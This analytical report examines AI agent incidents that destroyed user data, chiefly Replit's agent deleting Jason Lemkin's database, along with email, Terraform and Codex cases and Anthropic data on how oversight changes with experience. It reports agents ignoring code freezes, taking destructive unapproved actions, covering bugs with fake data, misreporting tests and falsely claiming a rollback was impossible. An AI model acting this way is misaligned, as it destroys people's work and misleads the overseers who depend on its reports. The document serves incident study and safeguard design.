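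### Lemkin's posts from 12 to 22 July

On 12 July Lemkin described his first days with Replit in a blog post, SaaStr's *Vibe Coding Is the Future*. He had built a prototype for fun in a few hours, a rough copy of an existing AI product, and he called putting an app online a "pure dopamine hit". He had then started a second project "for real", a product that people would pay for. After two and a half days and $200, he thought it was at most a tenth finished. He expected vibe coding to work for prototypes and internal tools, but he would still buy any software that had to work at three in the morning.

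His daily posts on X began on 13 July, which TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* counts as his fourth day with the agent. The posts mixed enthusiasm with some frustration. In his Day 7 post, he called Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood. Three and a half days into what he called his latest project, he had spent $607.70 on top of his $25 monthly plan, plus another $200 or more the day before. He expected to spend $8,000 a month at that rate and wrote that he wasn't even mad about it, according to The Register.

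Lemkin later explained in SaaStr's *The LIVE Complete Guide to Vibe Coding Without a Developer* that the app was meant to match company founders with executives. On Day 8, Thursday 17 July, he complained that the agent had been "lying and being deceptive all day". It had covered up bugs with fake data and reports, and had misreported a unit test (an automatic check on one part of a program). He was still pleased with the day's work, because the app's core pages were much better by the end of it.

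Then the agent deleted the database. *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* (Athrappully, 2025) reports that Lemkin noticed when a batch job failed and pressed the agent to explain why. The agent replied that it had destroyed records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. SaaStr later repeated these figures, but they come from the agent's own message. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database, but the rollback worked. Lemkin wrote that he would never trust Replit again. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) includes copies of his posts announcing the loss and the recovery, both dated 18 July, so the records were probably missing for less than a day.

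Lemkin was already back at work on 18 July. In a post reproduced by Geeks Around Globe, he wrote that he could not stop the agent from ignoring his code freezes "for more than a chat or two". On 20 July, by The Register's dating, the agent broke the freeze again in its first exchange with him that day, seconds after he had posted that nobody could enforce one. He kept working until he found that Replit could not guarantee a unit test would run without deleting a database. On 22 July he wrote that he had gone back to Replit because he knew it best and didn't expect its competitors to be much better.

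### When the deletion happened

The agent probably deleted the data late on 17 July or during the following night, although most reports, including the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, date the deletion to Day 9, 18 July. Lemkin's Day 9 post describes the previous day. It begins with "Yesterday" and recounts a full day of work that ended with the deletion.

Other details are consistent with this. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said he contacted Lemkin as soon as he saw the news on Friday morning, and 18 July was a Friday. According to the opening of Fast Company's interview with Masad, as quoted in a Spanish blog post, *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, Lemkin told the agent to freeze the code and later returned to find the records gone, so Day 9 may be when he found out about the deletion.

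The Register dates his posts a day later than TechTarget and LatestLY do, perhaps because of a time difference. It dates his complaint about a day of deception to 18 July and the rollback to 19 July. If the same shift applies to the other posts, he made the "addictive" remark on 16 July instead of 17 July, and the last freeze violation happened on 19 July.

The agent had already caused problems before it deleted the database. Lemkin had used it for about eight days rather than nine, and he spent some of that time on a different app. If the "latest project" in his Day 7 post was the executive app, the agent had been working on it for only about five days. During that time it had repeatedly ignored code freezes, and he had spent all of the last day catching it in fabrications.

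### What emptied the database

Masad confirmed that the agent deleted the data, but it is less clear how. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes messages in which the agent says it ran "npm run db:push" without permission. This kind of command changes a database's structure to match the design in the code and can remove tables the design no longer includes.

However, the agent also says that the database appeared empty before it ran the command, and that Drizzle, the tool behind the command, reported "No changes detected". If both statements are true, something else had probably emptied the database earlier, and the agent confessed to the wrong command. In another message, the agent says Lemkin told it to stop straight away, which is hard to reconcile with Fast Company's report that he returned to find the data gone.

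An agent's confession is weak evidence, and only Replit's logs could establish what happened. In a statement quoted by NDTV, Masad promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", but Replit does not appear to have published one.

### Testing each safeguard

The table puts the first four of the five questions to each safeguard in turn. The fifth, about accepted warnings, concerns Lemkin himself.

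| Question | Separate databases | Enforced code freeze | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it exist at first? | No | No, only an instruction | Replit had a rollback function; Lemkin made no manual backups |
| Did someone relax it on a known date? | No | No; Lemkin repeated the instruction | No sign of this |
| Was past success the reason? | There was nothing to relax | There was nothing to relax | Unknown |
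| Would it have stopped the act? | Very probably | Yes, if it covered database commands | No, but the rollback reversed the loss |

These answers mostly favour the missing-safeguard account. In its write-up of the deletion, SaaStr calls the shared database the biggest issue. It asks "Our fault?" and explains that nobody there had imagined one database served both purposes. Lemkin knew the general principle, and in his posts on 18 July he recalled his chief technology officer's first rule, "never, ever, never, ever touch the production database". He seems to have assumed that Replit's platform already followed it.

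Thom writes in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* that Replit deliberately used one database at first because this made changes simpler. Some customers knew about the danger and were asking how to separate the two kinds of data by January 2025, about six months before the deletion. In the Replit forum thread *Manage DEV STAGING AND PROD*, one user called a partial workaround "not safe at all" because an untested change could destroy the database. Another warned that Replit's agent would wrongly tell people they could have separate databases within one project. So even if Lemkin had asked the agent, it might have falsely reassured him.

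Separate test and production databases might not have protected Lemkin's records. SaaStr believes they would have prevented the deletion entirely, which is true if the executives' records had been in the production database and the agent could write only to the test one. But the app had not launched, and people building an app often want to test it with real data. One user in the same forum thread asked for this after Replit had separated the databases. If Lemkin had kept the only copy of his records in the test database, the agent could still have deleted them.

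The freeze relied on instructions to the agent, which nothing enforced. Lemkin's project included a file with an instruction to make no more changes without explicit permission. According to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), he had also told the agent to show all proposed changes before making them. This was in effect a home-made approval prompt.

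### Looking for a safeguard that loosened

The closest thing to gradual drift is Lemkin's move from a toy app to a real one. After the first prototype went well, he used the same agent for a product that would hold real people's details. Like Summer Yue's move from a small test inbox to her real one, this increased the harm a mistake could do. But he had made the move by 12 July, within his first few days of use, and it did not remove any barrier. His posts don't show when he loaded the executives' records. If he waited until the agent had worked well on invented data, that would be good evidence for drift.

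He also used the agent more. He spent about $80 a day on the second project up to 12 July, about $174 a day over the three and a half days covered in a later post, and at least $200 on the day before that post. If charges roughly track the number of actions, the agent's daily actions more than doubled within a week, which would have made an accident more likely even if no one relaxed a safeguard.

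In a later SaaStr post, *We've Now Shipped 3 Vibe Coded Apps to Production*, Lemkin blames himself for "blind trust in the AI". He writes that he had no fallback plan and left the agent to manage the database without proper oversight or manual backups. Trust certainly contributed, but he describes precautions he never took, rather than backups he used to make and later stopped making.

His later accounts also differ from what he wrote in July. In July he projected that he would spend $8,000 a month, but the later post treats that as money he was already spending. In the *LIVE Complete Guide*, he quotes the agent's "exact message" about the deletion, but the wording differs from the messages in his July screenshots. The July posts are therefore better evidence of what he did and thought at the time.

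After the deletion, Lemkin gave the agent a longer prompt, written with Claude's help, and wrote that he was being "much more careful with rollback points". The prompt was another unenforced instruction, and it didn't work for long. His greater care with rollback points offered some protection because it made the next loss easier to undo.

### Did he come to accept the warnings?

The drift account's claim that people come to accept warnings fits this case better than its claim that they relax controls. Lemkin wrote that he had got out of bed excited to return to Replit even though it constantly ignored his freezes. He seems to have treated the violations as a nuisance to work around. As far as his posts show, they had not yet destroyed any work that he couldn't redo, which is how people come to tolerate a warning. However, he wrote this after the deletion, about his mood on the previous morning.

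His objections did not soften, which suggests that the violations had not come to seem normal to him. He said he had told the agent eleven times in capital letters not to do something. According to SaaStr's account, this was about the freeze, but in The Register's article the remark follows a description of a database of 4,000 fictional people. Either way, he was still protesting after many violations, and his complaint on 20 July was at least as strong as the earlier ones.

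He may also have kept going for other reasons. He had spent hundreds of dollars, was enjoying himself, and was posting daily about a public challenge. The post about the deletion eventually drew almost 2.5 million views, so stopping would have ended a series that many people were following.

The warnings also looked less serious than they were because Lemkin didn't know that the agent could reach the live data. He knew by 17 July that it disobeyed him, but someone who believes that the databases are separate can reasonably expect an agent that ignores a code freeze to damage only code, which is usually easy to restore. He no longer had this excuse for dismissing the warnings when he resumed work on 18 July, though by then he also knew that the rollback worked.

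He thinks more caution would not have prevented the deletion. He told Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, that if he had known how often AI makes false claims, "the same things would have happened", but he would have challenged the agent when it told him the data was gone. He has an interest in saying so, but it is plausible, since he was already watching the agent and objecting to what it did. A rule to stop the first time the agent broke a freeze would have saved the database, but he would have had to give up on the project within days.

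### An unsurprising error

A sudden model error explains the timing of the deletion reasonably well. Nothing in Lemkin's posts suggests that he checked the agent less on 17 July than on earlier days, and he was catching its mistakes all that day. The Stack reported that the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and no report mentions a change of model just before the deletion.

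But the agent was unreliable, and deleting the database was not its only failure. Lemkin wrote that a freeze held for only a chat or two. He never gave a count of the violations, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the agent broke a freeze 20 times a day, and one violation in 100 emptied the database. The average wait for a deletion would be five days. Someone who had counted the violations could have expected a deletion, though not predicted the day.

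Routine work may also have been enough to cause the loss, as it often was in Wang and colleagues' reconstruction. Lemkin found that Replit could not promise to run a unit test safely, which suggests that the tests on his system could also wipe live data.

Although the agent deleted a "production database", no customers were relying on the app, which Lemkin later confirmed had never launched. The Stack calls it a quickly made pet project. Several headlines repeated the agent's claim to have destroyed "months of work", but the app was little more than a week old. The contact records may have taken longer to collect.

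### What Replit changed

Masad responded publicly on 20 July, writing that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible", and offered Lemkin a refund. He said that Replit had started to separate test and production databases automatically "to prevent this categorically", and was working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without it changing anything. He added that Replit already had backups that could restore a whole project with one click, but that the agent had lacked access to the internal documentation and Replit would now make the agent search it.

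Replit's nearest equivalent to a public postmortem is its blog post *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding*, which presents the new features as a way to avoid a repeat of Lemkin's experience. Replit released the separate databases in beta for new apps first and said it would move existing apps over automatically. According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent now reads production data through a read-only copy and cannot delete from it.

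Replit's main fix was a barrier that works even if the agent ignores every instruction, which suggests that Replit saw the shared database as the decisive weakness. If it had thought Lemkin had become careless, it would probably have warned users, and if it had blamed a freak mistake by the model, it could have changed the model or its prompt. The only announced fix aimed at the agent's own behaviour was the documentation search, which addressed the false claim about the rollback, not the deletion.

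However, Replit's fixes are limited evidence of why the agent emptied the database. They show which barrier Replit thought would work next time, and Replit could add a second database much more easily than it could make another company's models obey instructions. It began the rollout within days, so it had probably been working on separate databases already and might have introduced them even without the deletion.

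The planning mode is a weaker fix for the code freeze problem. SaaStr welcomed it as a way to keep talking to the agent during a freeze, but doubted that it would enforce one. The user has to switch the mode on, and the agent can change things again as soon as the user goes back to building.

Separating the databases also changed how recovery works. The Stack found that when Lemkin lost his data, Replit's documentation already said a rollback would reverse database changes in the development environment. That environment shared its database with production, which had exposed his live records but also meant that the rollback restored them. Under the current system, according to Replit's *Data recovery*, a rollback never changes the production database, and users restore production data separately.

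Lemkin called the changes "mega improvements" in his reply to Masad, quoted by Tom's Hardware. He went on to build more than a dozen apps, according to SaaStr's *Vibe Coding*. But he kept more than ten years of SaaStr's articles on its old WordPress site, where the agent could not reach them. He also advises other users to roll back at least once a day while actively building.

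## Deletions after users had widened an agent's access

Replit had never given Lemkin a barrier to remove. Other users started with one, or with a smaller and safer place for the agent to work, but had given it up by the time the agent deleted their data. If gradual drift explains any of the published cases, these are the most likely ones.

### From a test inbox to the real one

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using OpenClaw to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. This worked for weeks on a small "toy" inbox. Then she pointed the agent at her real inbox and told it "don't action until I tell you to". Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reproduces her posts about what followed, the first dated 23 February 2026.

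The real inbox was so large that it triggered context compaction, and according to Yue the shortened record no longer contained her instruction to wait. The agent began deleting emails in bulk. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed every process. By then the agent had deleted hundreds of emails.

When someone on X asked whether she had been testing the agent's guardrails on purpose, she called it a rookie mistake and wrote, "Got overconfident because this workflow had been working on my toy inbox for weeks." Few of these users' statements support the drift account so directly. She wrote it after the loss, but it deserves some weight because it was embarrassing for someone in her job to admit.

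It is less clear what she had loosened. She told the agent to wait, as a careful user would. She had already tightened its standing instructions by deleting every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find. She also noticed the agent's deletions as they happened, so she had not stopped paying attention.

Yue gave up a real safeguard when she moved the agent off the test inbox, where it could delete only toy emails. But tests are meant to end, and moving to real data after weeks of good results is sensible. NASA's engineers departed from a written requirement, whereas Yue does not seem to have had a rule, such as keeping the agent to small inboxes, that she then came to ignore.

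She misjudged what the test could show. The failure required an inbox large enough to trigger compaction, and the toy inbox was always too small. Her weeks of clean runs therefore never tested for this failure, and more weeks with the same inbox wouldn't have either. An afternoon of testing on a copy of the real inbox might have exposed the problem.

The approval step was also weaker than it looked, because it was only a sentence in the conversation. Nothing in her posts suggests that the harness enforced it on either inbox. A login that could read emails but not delete them would have prevented the deletions whatever happened to that sentence. The lack of enforcement was harmless on the toy inbox but became dangerous on the real one. Her overconfidence helps explain why she switched inboxes without adding a second safeguard. But she made one large change, and a safeguard that had always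 been weak then failed for a new reason, which is quite different from the gradual erosion that Vaughan and Snook describe.

This reading depends on Yue's diagnosis that compaction caused the deletions, and she was not certain of it. Another user suggested that leftover instructions to be proactive had caused them, and she replied that she might have missed something. If those instructions were the cause, the same failure could have happened on the toy inbox, and her weeks without trouble there were partly luck.

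### Grigorev's hour with Terraform

Three days after Yue's post, Alexey Grigorev lost the database behind DataTalks.Club, which runs free courses in data engineering and machine learning. Writing as alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, he dates the start of the work to about 10 p.m. on 26 February 2026 and the deletion to about 11 p.m. He later went through the events again in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

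He was using Claude Code to run Terraform, a tool that builds and destroys cloud systems from a written description. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a state file. The "plan" command compares the description with the state file and shows what Terraform would create, change or remove. The "apply" command makes those changes, and "destroy" removes the resources listed in the state file. These commands therefore need the right state file in the folder to work correctly.

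Grigorev wanted to move a new website to Amazon's cloud. Claude advised him to use a separate Terraform project, but he put the site into the existing project for the course platform, which he thought would save $5 to $10 a month. He had recently changed laptops, and the Terraform state file was still on the old one.

Without the state file, Terraform treated the whole course platform as missing and planned to rebuild it. According to Rootly, the plan listed about a hundred new resources when Grigorev expected five or six. Claude Code was running in a mode that skips permission checks, so it started applying the plan while he was still thinking about the number. He stopped it, but by then it had created some duplicates.

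Grigorev told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those, using Amazon's command-line tool. He says he also told it not to touch production and to show him the list first. While it worked, he fetched an archive containing the old state file and pointed the agent to it, intending it for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, and he didn't notice that the old state file had replaced the new one.

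Some of the duplicates could not be deleted cleanly, so the agent proposed "terraform destroy" as a simpler way to remove them. That might have worked a few minutes earlier, but with the old state file in place, the command applied to the live platform. It deleted the database and its automatic snapshots, the network and the servers. Amazon found a copy of the database that Grigorev could not see in his account and restored it 24 hours later, with 1,943,200 rows in one table.

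### When did he start to rely on the agent?

In his postmortem, Grigorev seems to admit to gradual drift. He writes that he "over-relied on the AI agent to run Terraform commands" and that delegating them "removed the last safety layer". Nolan (2026) likewise reports in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* that Grigorev had removed safety checks by letting the agent make and carry out the changes from start to finish.

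If he removed a layer, he must once have had it. But he doesn't say when he last checked and ran these commands himself, when he first let Claude Code do it, or when he first skipped the permission checks. Many Claude Code users use bypass mode, so his use of it that evening is little evidence that he had once been more careful.

The confidence he describes is mostly in himself, and he doesn't describe a run of good results that led him to trust the agent. He teaches Terraform, and he told Rootly that he knew this project well enough to change it if someone woke him at night. He thinks he still suffers from "overconfidence in my Terraform skills". Someone with that confidence might take risks with an agent on the first day.

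The only change he dates happened within the hour. At first he stopped the agent because of a strange plan and asked to see a list before it deleted anything. Later he watched it propose a much more sweeping command and let it run. This looks like drift on a very small scale, but he doesn't say that he relaxed because the earlier deletions had gone well. He thought the state file listed only the duplicates, which would have made the command a tidy way to finish. He was wrong about that, but his standard for what was safe may not have changed.

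Proper review would probably have saved the database. Terraform normally lists what it is about to destroy and waits for the user to type "yes", but in his timeline he describes the command that deleted the database as "auto-approve", an option that skips this step. He had earlier balked at a hundred unexpected resources, so he would presumably have balked at seeing his production database on the list. In Gupta's case, by contrast, each command looked right even to a careful reader.

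The user also had warnings. Claude had advised against sharing the infrastructure, and the first plan was obviously wrong. He rejected the advice because sharing would save a few dollars, an example of the cost pressure Rasmussen describes, but he did respond to the faulty plan. Two warnings during one job are too few to show that he had come to see them as normal.

Several safeguards were missing for reasons unrelated to trust in an agent. Grigorev worked alone, so he saw no point in separate Terraform projects for development and production. He had not fully tested his backups and did not know that deleting the database could delete them too. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* attributes the loss to "improper supervision" and to permissions that nobody had narrowed. Weak supervision might have developed gradually, but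 the permissions could have been too broad since he built the system.

His remedies address both. He now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself, and he exports a nightly backup to storage outside Terraform's reach. Going back to reviewing plans might have been enough if he had merely lost an old habit of doing so.

### A deleted home folder

On 10 July 2026, the day after OpenAI released GPT-5.6, Matt Shumer, an investor in AI companies, lost most of the files on his Mac. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, he was running GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultra, a highly autonomous Codex mode. A sub-agent, which handles part of the main agent's work, was cleaning up when it ran a command to delete his entire home folder. Shumer stopped it, but it had already done a lot of damage.

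On a Mac, $HOME stands for the path of the user's home folder, and programs look it up to find that folder. In the statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI explains that the model tries to change $HOME to point to a temporary folder, then "makes an honest mistake" and deletes the real home folder.

Sottiaux doesn't explain the step in between, but the way command shells work suggests a possible one. A new value for $HOME lasts only in the shell where the agent set it and in programs started from that shell. If the agent opens a new shell to clean up, $HOME again means the real home folder, and a command to delete "$HOME" would delete that folder instead of the one the agent had set.

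Someone reading such a command might well approve it, especially after seeing the agent create a temporary folder under that name. In Shumer's case, though, the command in the database's description contains the full path of his home folder, so an approval prompt showing it would have given him a fair chance to refuse. The sandbox would have been more reliable, because it would have blocked the command without anyone reading it.

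Other models have made similar errors. In December, Willison (2025) quoted Claude's explanation of how Claude Code had deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. The agent had listed three project folders for deletion and added "~/", which refers to the home folder, at the end. Because two companies' models have made such errors, they are hard to attribute to one user's habits.

### A test that emptied a live database

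Three days after Shumer's loss, GPT-5.6 Sol emptied a production database belonging to Bruno Lemos, a software engineer. He had asked for seed data, invented records for testing a program on one's own computer. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672*, the agent ran the project's tests and then a cleanup that emptied the table of users and any tables linked to it. The project had the live database's address listed as the address of its test database.

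Lemos's loss of a database at a hosting company was unrelated to the $HOME error. Sottiaux's explanation of that error covers only deleted files, though press reports often group the two cases. Lemos's loss is much closer to Wang and colleagues' reconstruction of the Replit case, in which an agent wiped production records by running the project's own tests.

This case fits the missing-safeguard account well. A person who trusted the label "test database" could have made the same mistake. It isn't clear from the reports who entered the live address or when, so Lemos may once have had a separate test database. If he did, someone must have changed the address, and it would be useful to know whether they did it to save time or by mistake.

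Lemos could have learned little about this danger from a long clean record with an earlier agent. If that agent had run the same tests and cleanup with the same address, it would presumably have emptied the database already. More likely the address was recent, or nobody had run that cleanup before. Yue's toy inbox was weak evidence for the same reason, because neither record necessarily included the situation that caused the loss.

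The sandbox's default block on network use might have helped here too, though Lemos may have lifted it for another task. Ticong reports that Shumer acknowledged using full-access mode but mentions no such acknowledgment from Lemos.

### What OpenAI's finding does and does not show

Sottiaux wrote that the file deletions "most commonly" happened when users had turned on full-access mode and were running Codex without its sandbox or auto review, an automated check that blocks risky actions. His team had looked at only a handful of reports. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* changes "most commonly" to "almost always", which is a stronger claim.

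OpenAI's finding is good evidence that the sandbox these users had switched off would have prevented the deletions, but it doesn't show whether any of them had previously worked with it on, or why they stopped. An agent inside a working sandbox cannot delete the home folder, so nearly all such deletions have to come from sessions without one. OpenAI would have found the same pattern if every user had chosen full access in the first minute, so the pattern doesn't support the drift account over sudden error.

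Some of these users may not have chosen full access. In August 2026 OpenAI changed Codex, and Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Decoder, reports that the company fixed a way for full-access mode to turn on unintentionally. If that is right, a user could have lost the sandbox without choosing to, and a record that it was off would not be evidence of carelessness. Nothing indicates that this happened to Shumer.

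In July, Sottiaux had also promised a new developer message (OpenAI's standing instructions to the model), guidance towards safer modes and more safeguards in the harness, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*. According to Renascence, Codex now checks the target of a deletion command before running it. An unsigned summary, Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, adds that OpenAI told the model not to reuse names such as $HOME and trained it further against destructive behaviour.

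Both August accounts are second-hand, so their details may be wrong. If they are broadly right, OpenAI addressed the model's errors, a missing check and the users' settings. Its measures are therefore compatible with all three explanations, whereas Replit's main fix suggested a missing barrier.

Sottiaux also wrote that Codex should not behave this way even when a user has turned the protections off. A user in full-access mode accepts that mistakes can affect the whole computer, but not that a routine cleanup will delete everything on it.

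### Trust carried over to a new model

Neither Shumer nor Lemos can have used the public release of GPT-5.6 Sol for long. It had been out for one day when Shumer lost his files and four days when Lemos lost his database.

If either man drifted, he must have done so with an earlier model. That is quite possible, but the reports on their cases don't give the models they had used before or the date they first used full access, so the drift account relies here on an undocumented history.

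A new model could plausibly inherit the access a user gave its predecessor, because permission settings belong to the harness and can stay the same when the user switches models. Suppose a developer keeps GPT-5.5 in the sandbox for a month, then gives it full access because it has done well. When GPT-5.6 arrives, the developer selects it from a menu without changing any permissions, and it starts with full access without first spending a month in the sandbox.

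Some of that trust is reasonable. Successive models from one company usually have a lot in common, and they run in much the same harness, so one model's record is evidence about the next. But that evidence is weakest for whatever the company has changed. In this case, the changes included Sol's greater tendency to overreach, which OpenAI had reported before release.

The older models had also been less safe than many users realised. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, contains complaints about GPT-5.4, the model before GPT-5.5. One user reported on 7 March 2026 that files had vanished from their desktop and several project folders during normal work in full-access mode. Another asked the agent to delete unneeded project files and lost about 700 GB from the C: drive. Months later, a user who had lost 1.5 TB to Sol wrote in the thread that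 they had thought the problem was new.

Even a long and genuine clean record with GPT-5.4 would have told that user less about the risk than the forum could.

The model running a job can also be replaced partway through. In August 2026 the developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude Fable for a script that would give each of his agents its own temporary folder and clear it afterwards. Tom's Hardware reports that Fable began an adversarial review of the script, which involved running a second copy of itself. Anthropic's harness flagged the work as risky and switched the session to Opus 5, then to the older Opus 4.8.

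Opus 4.8 tested whether the script would refuse to delete the home folder, and the script correctly identified that folder as dangerous. But the test's cleanup step reused the variable that held the home folder's path, so it deleted the folder. Guillemot lost 700 GB, though he recovered most of it from version histories, session logs and other records.

Guillemot may have come to trust Fable, but a different model was doing the work by the end. Tom's Hardware speculates that Fable might have caught the mistake because it is better at coding. Guillemot used agents frequently but had no daily backup, and the article doesn't say whether he had ever kept one.

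### A sandbox switched off the day before

Google's Antigravity erased the photographer's D: drive in November 2025 while he was using Turbo mode, its auto-approve setting. Google had released Antigravity only that month, so he cannot have used it for long. It is unclear from the published accounts whether he chose Turbo at the start or after a few good days with approval prompts on.

The clearest sequence comes from a less famous case in the Codex thread. The user first ran the Windows app with its sandbox on. The agent could create files there only by running Python scripts, so the user gave it full access. "It was fine initially," they wrote, but a day later they lost about 240 GB of data after asking GPT-5.4 to move some downloaded source code from the C: drive to D:, which had more room. The lost data included their downloads and their own code, and four recovery programs failed to restore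 most of it in usable form.

Here the user removed the sandbox because it was getting in the way, not because the agent had earned their trust. The sandbox would probably have prevented the loss, since many of the files were outside the project folder. We know only roughly when the user removed it, because in the same post they also wrote that they had started using the app "today".

This user turned the sandbox off before the good day, so the good day cannot have caused that decision, though it might have discouraged them from turning the sandbox back on. They also mention that Cursor, Windsurf and other agents had never done this to them. Their experience with those tools may have made full access seem safe, but they don't give that as their reason.

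The table puts the five questions to the safeguard that matters most in each case.

| Case | Safeguard | Did it exist at first? | When did the user relax it? | Was past success the reason? | Would it have stopped the act? | Had the user come to accept warnings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue | Separate test inbox | Yes | By 23 February 2026 | Yes, by her account | Yes | No sign of this |
| Grigorev | His own review of Terraform commands | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Probably | No; he acted on one of two |
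| Shumer | Sandbox | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |
| Lemos | Separate test database | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |
| Antigravity user | Approval prompts | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Only if he read them | Unknown |
| Codex user on Windows | Sandbox | Yes | About a day before | No, it was in the way | Probably | No sign of this |

Other users in the Codex thread lost files before they had much time to become less careful. One user, who had just subscribed, asked the agent to move a project folder and then found that it had deleted other files next to the folder. The deleted files survived as copies on a separate storage device.

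A Mac user reported that everything in a friend's Documents folder vanished on 22 September 2026, the day the friend first installed Codex. The friend had kept the sandbox and approval prompts on. The session log contained no command to delete the documents, and the Trash had changed five seconds before the app began its first conversation. The poster suspected that the app had deleted them during setup, in which case the agent made no mistake. OpenAI has not confirmed this in the thread.

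## Whether supervision weakens as trouble-free use accumulates

Most published cases lack evidence of when and why the user relaxed a safeguard. Data from many users can show whether people tend to check agents less as they gain experience, and experiments can test whether good results are the reason.

### How Claude Code users change with experience

The main public data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic could see only isolated actions in the interactions that came through its public API, which other companies use to build agents on its models. It could link sessions together in Claude Code, its own product. Among Claude Code users who had signed up after 19 September 2025, it compared the habits of those who had used the product more with those who had used it less.

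| Measure | Earlier | Later | What Anthropic compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions on full auto-approve | About 20% | Over 40% | Users with fewer than 50 sessions and users with 750 |
| Turns the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% | Users with around 10 sessions and more experienced users |
| Length of the longest turns | Under 25 minutes | Over 45 minutes | October 2025 and January 2026 |
| Interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff | 5.4 | 3.3 | August and December 2025 |

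A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The auto-approve and interruption figures compare people with different amounts of experience. The other two figures compare different dates, so new models and new users could also have affected them.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and hardly changed over these months. The figure for the longest turns is the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds. That figure rose smoothly instead of jumping whenever a new model came out, so Anthropic doubts that better models are the whole explanation. Anthropic suggests that heavy users may have come to trust the agent and given it more ambitious tasks, while the product improved.

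### Less oversight, or a different kind

The drift account predicts the rise in auto-approval. Over hundreds of good sessions, people gradually stop checking each action.

Anthropic prefers to interpret the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users have moved from approving the agent's actions to watching them. New users approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Software suits this approach because people can test and review the results before releasing them.

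The interruptions are weaker evidence of continued supervision than they seem. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by reason. Most commonly, in 32% of cases, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. The other published reasons are that users had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed the requirements. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but the list has no category for that. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

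Even at the higher rate, 91 of every 100 turns run without an interruption. The Decoder wrote of the same data that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

A person watching an agent can also be too slow to stop it. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and Summer Yue lost hundreds of emails although she saw the deletions as they happened. For actions like these, an approval prompt is the only human check that comes before the harm. For a bad edit that the version history can reverse, watching works just as well and is much less tedious.

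So approving fewer actions by hand may be justified for most actions and still be dangerous for a few. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of actions in the API data are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A user could reasonably stop approving each of the other 99.2%, but full auto-approve also lets the irreversible ones through.

The figures for Anthropic's staff are better evidence that supervising less can be reasonable. Their interventions fell by 39% while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so they may have stepped in less because the agent needed less help. But the success rate is based on Claude's own judgment of which sessions succeeded, and it may not reflect cases where an agent completes its task but deletes something else along the way.

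Anthropic also keeps an internal log of agents' misbehaviour. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists examples from it, including deleted remote branches of code and attempted changes to the structure of a production database. Comparing a monthly count from that log with the falling number of interventions would give much better evidence of whether the staff had relaxed their supervision too far.

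### Why the answer depends on harm rates

These results show how people check, but not how much harm they fail to prevent. The data suggest that the catch probability in the earlier formula changes, but they don't include the error rate or the losses.

Two users could look the same in Anthropic's chart even if one's risk had fallen and the other's had risen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each user at first catches two in ten of the agent's destructive actions, and only one in ten after switching to auto-approve. If the first user's agent has meanwhile become half as likely to take such actions, that user's daily risk has fallen by about 44%. If the second user's agent is no better and is given four times as much work, that user's daily risk is 4.5 times what it was.

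To choose between the two readings, researchers would have to compare the same users' tenth and 750th sessions, counting the destructive actions that users failed to stop per thousand risky actions. Anthropic is best placed to try this because it can link sessions in Claude Code.

The closest published figures on this question are from August 2026, when Anthropic re-examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database. In auto mode, where a classifier reviews actions, the share was 2.4%.

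This suggests that people can turn off prompts without becoming less safe if something else takes over the checking. It doesn't show what happens when nothing replaces the prompts.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk of using either mode. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share with serious harm would be lower there even if the two modes were equally dangerous. And Anthropic gives no breakdown by experience, which is needed to test the drift account.

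### The users who stay

People with 750 sessions are an unusual group. Anthropic published its study 152 days after 19 September, so anyone who signed up after that date and reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. These users may have had different habits from the start.

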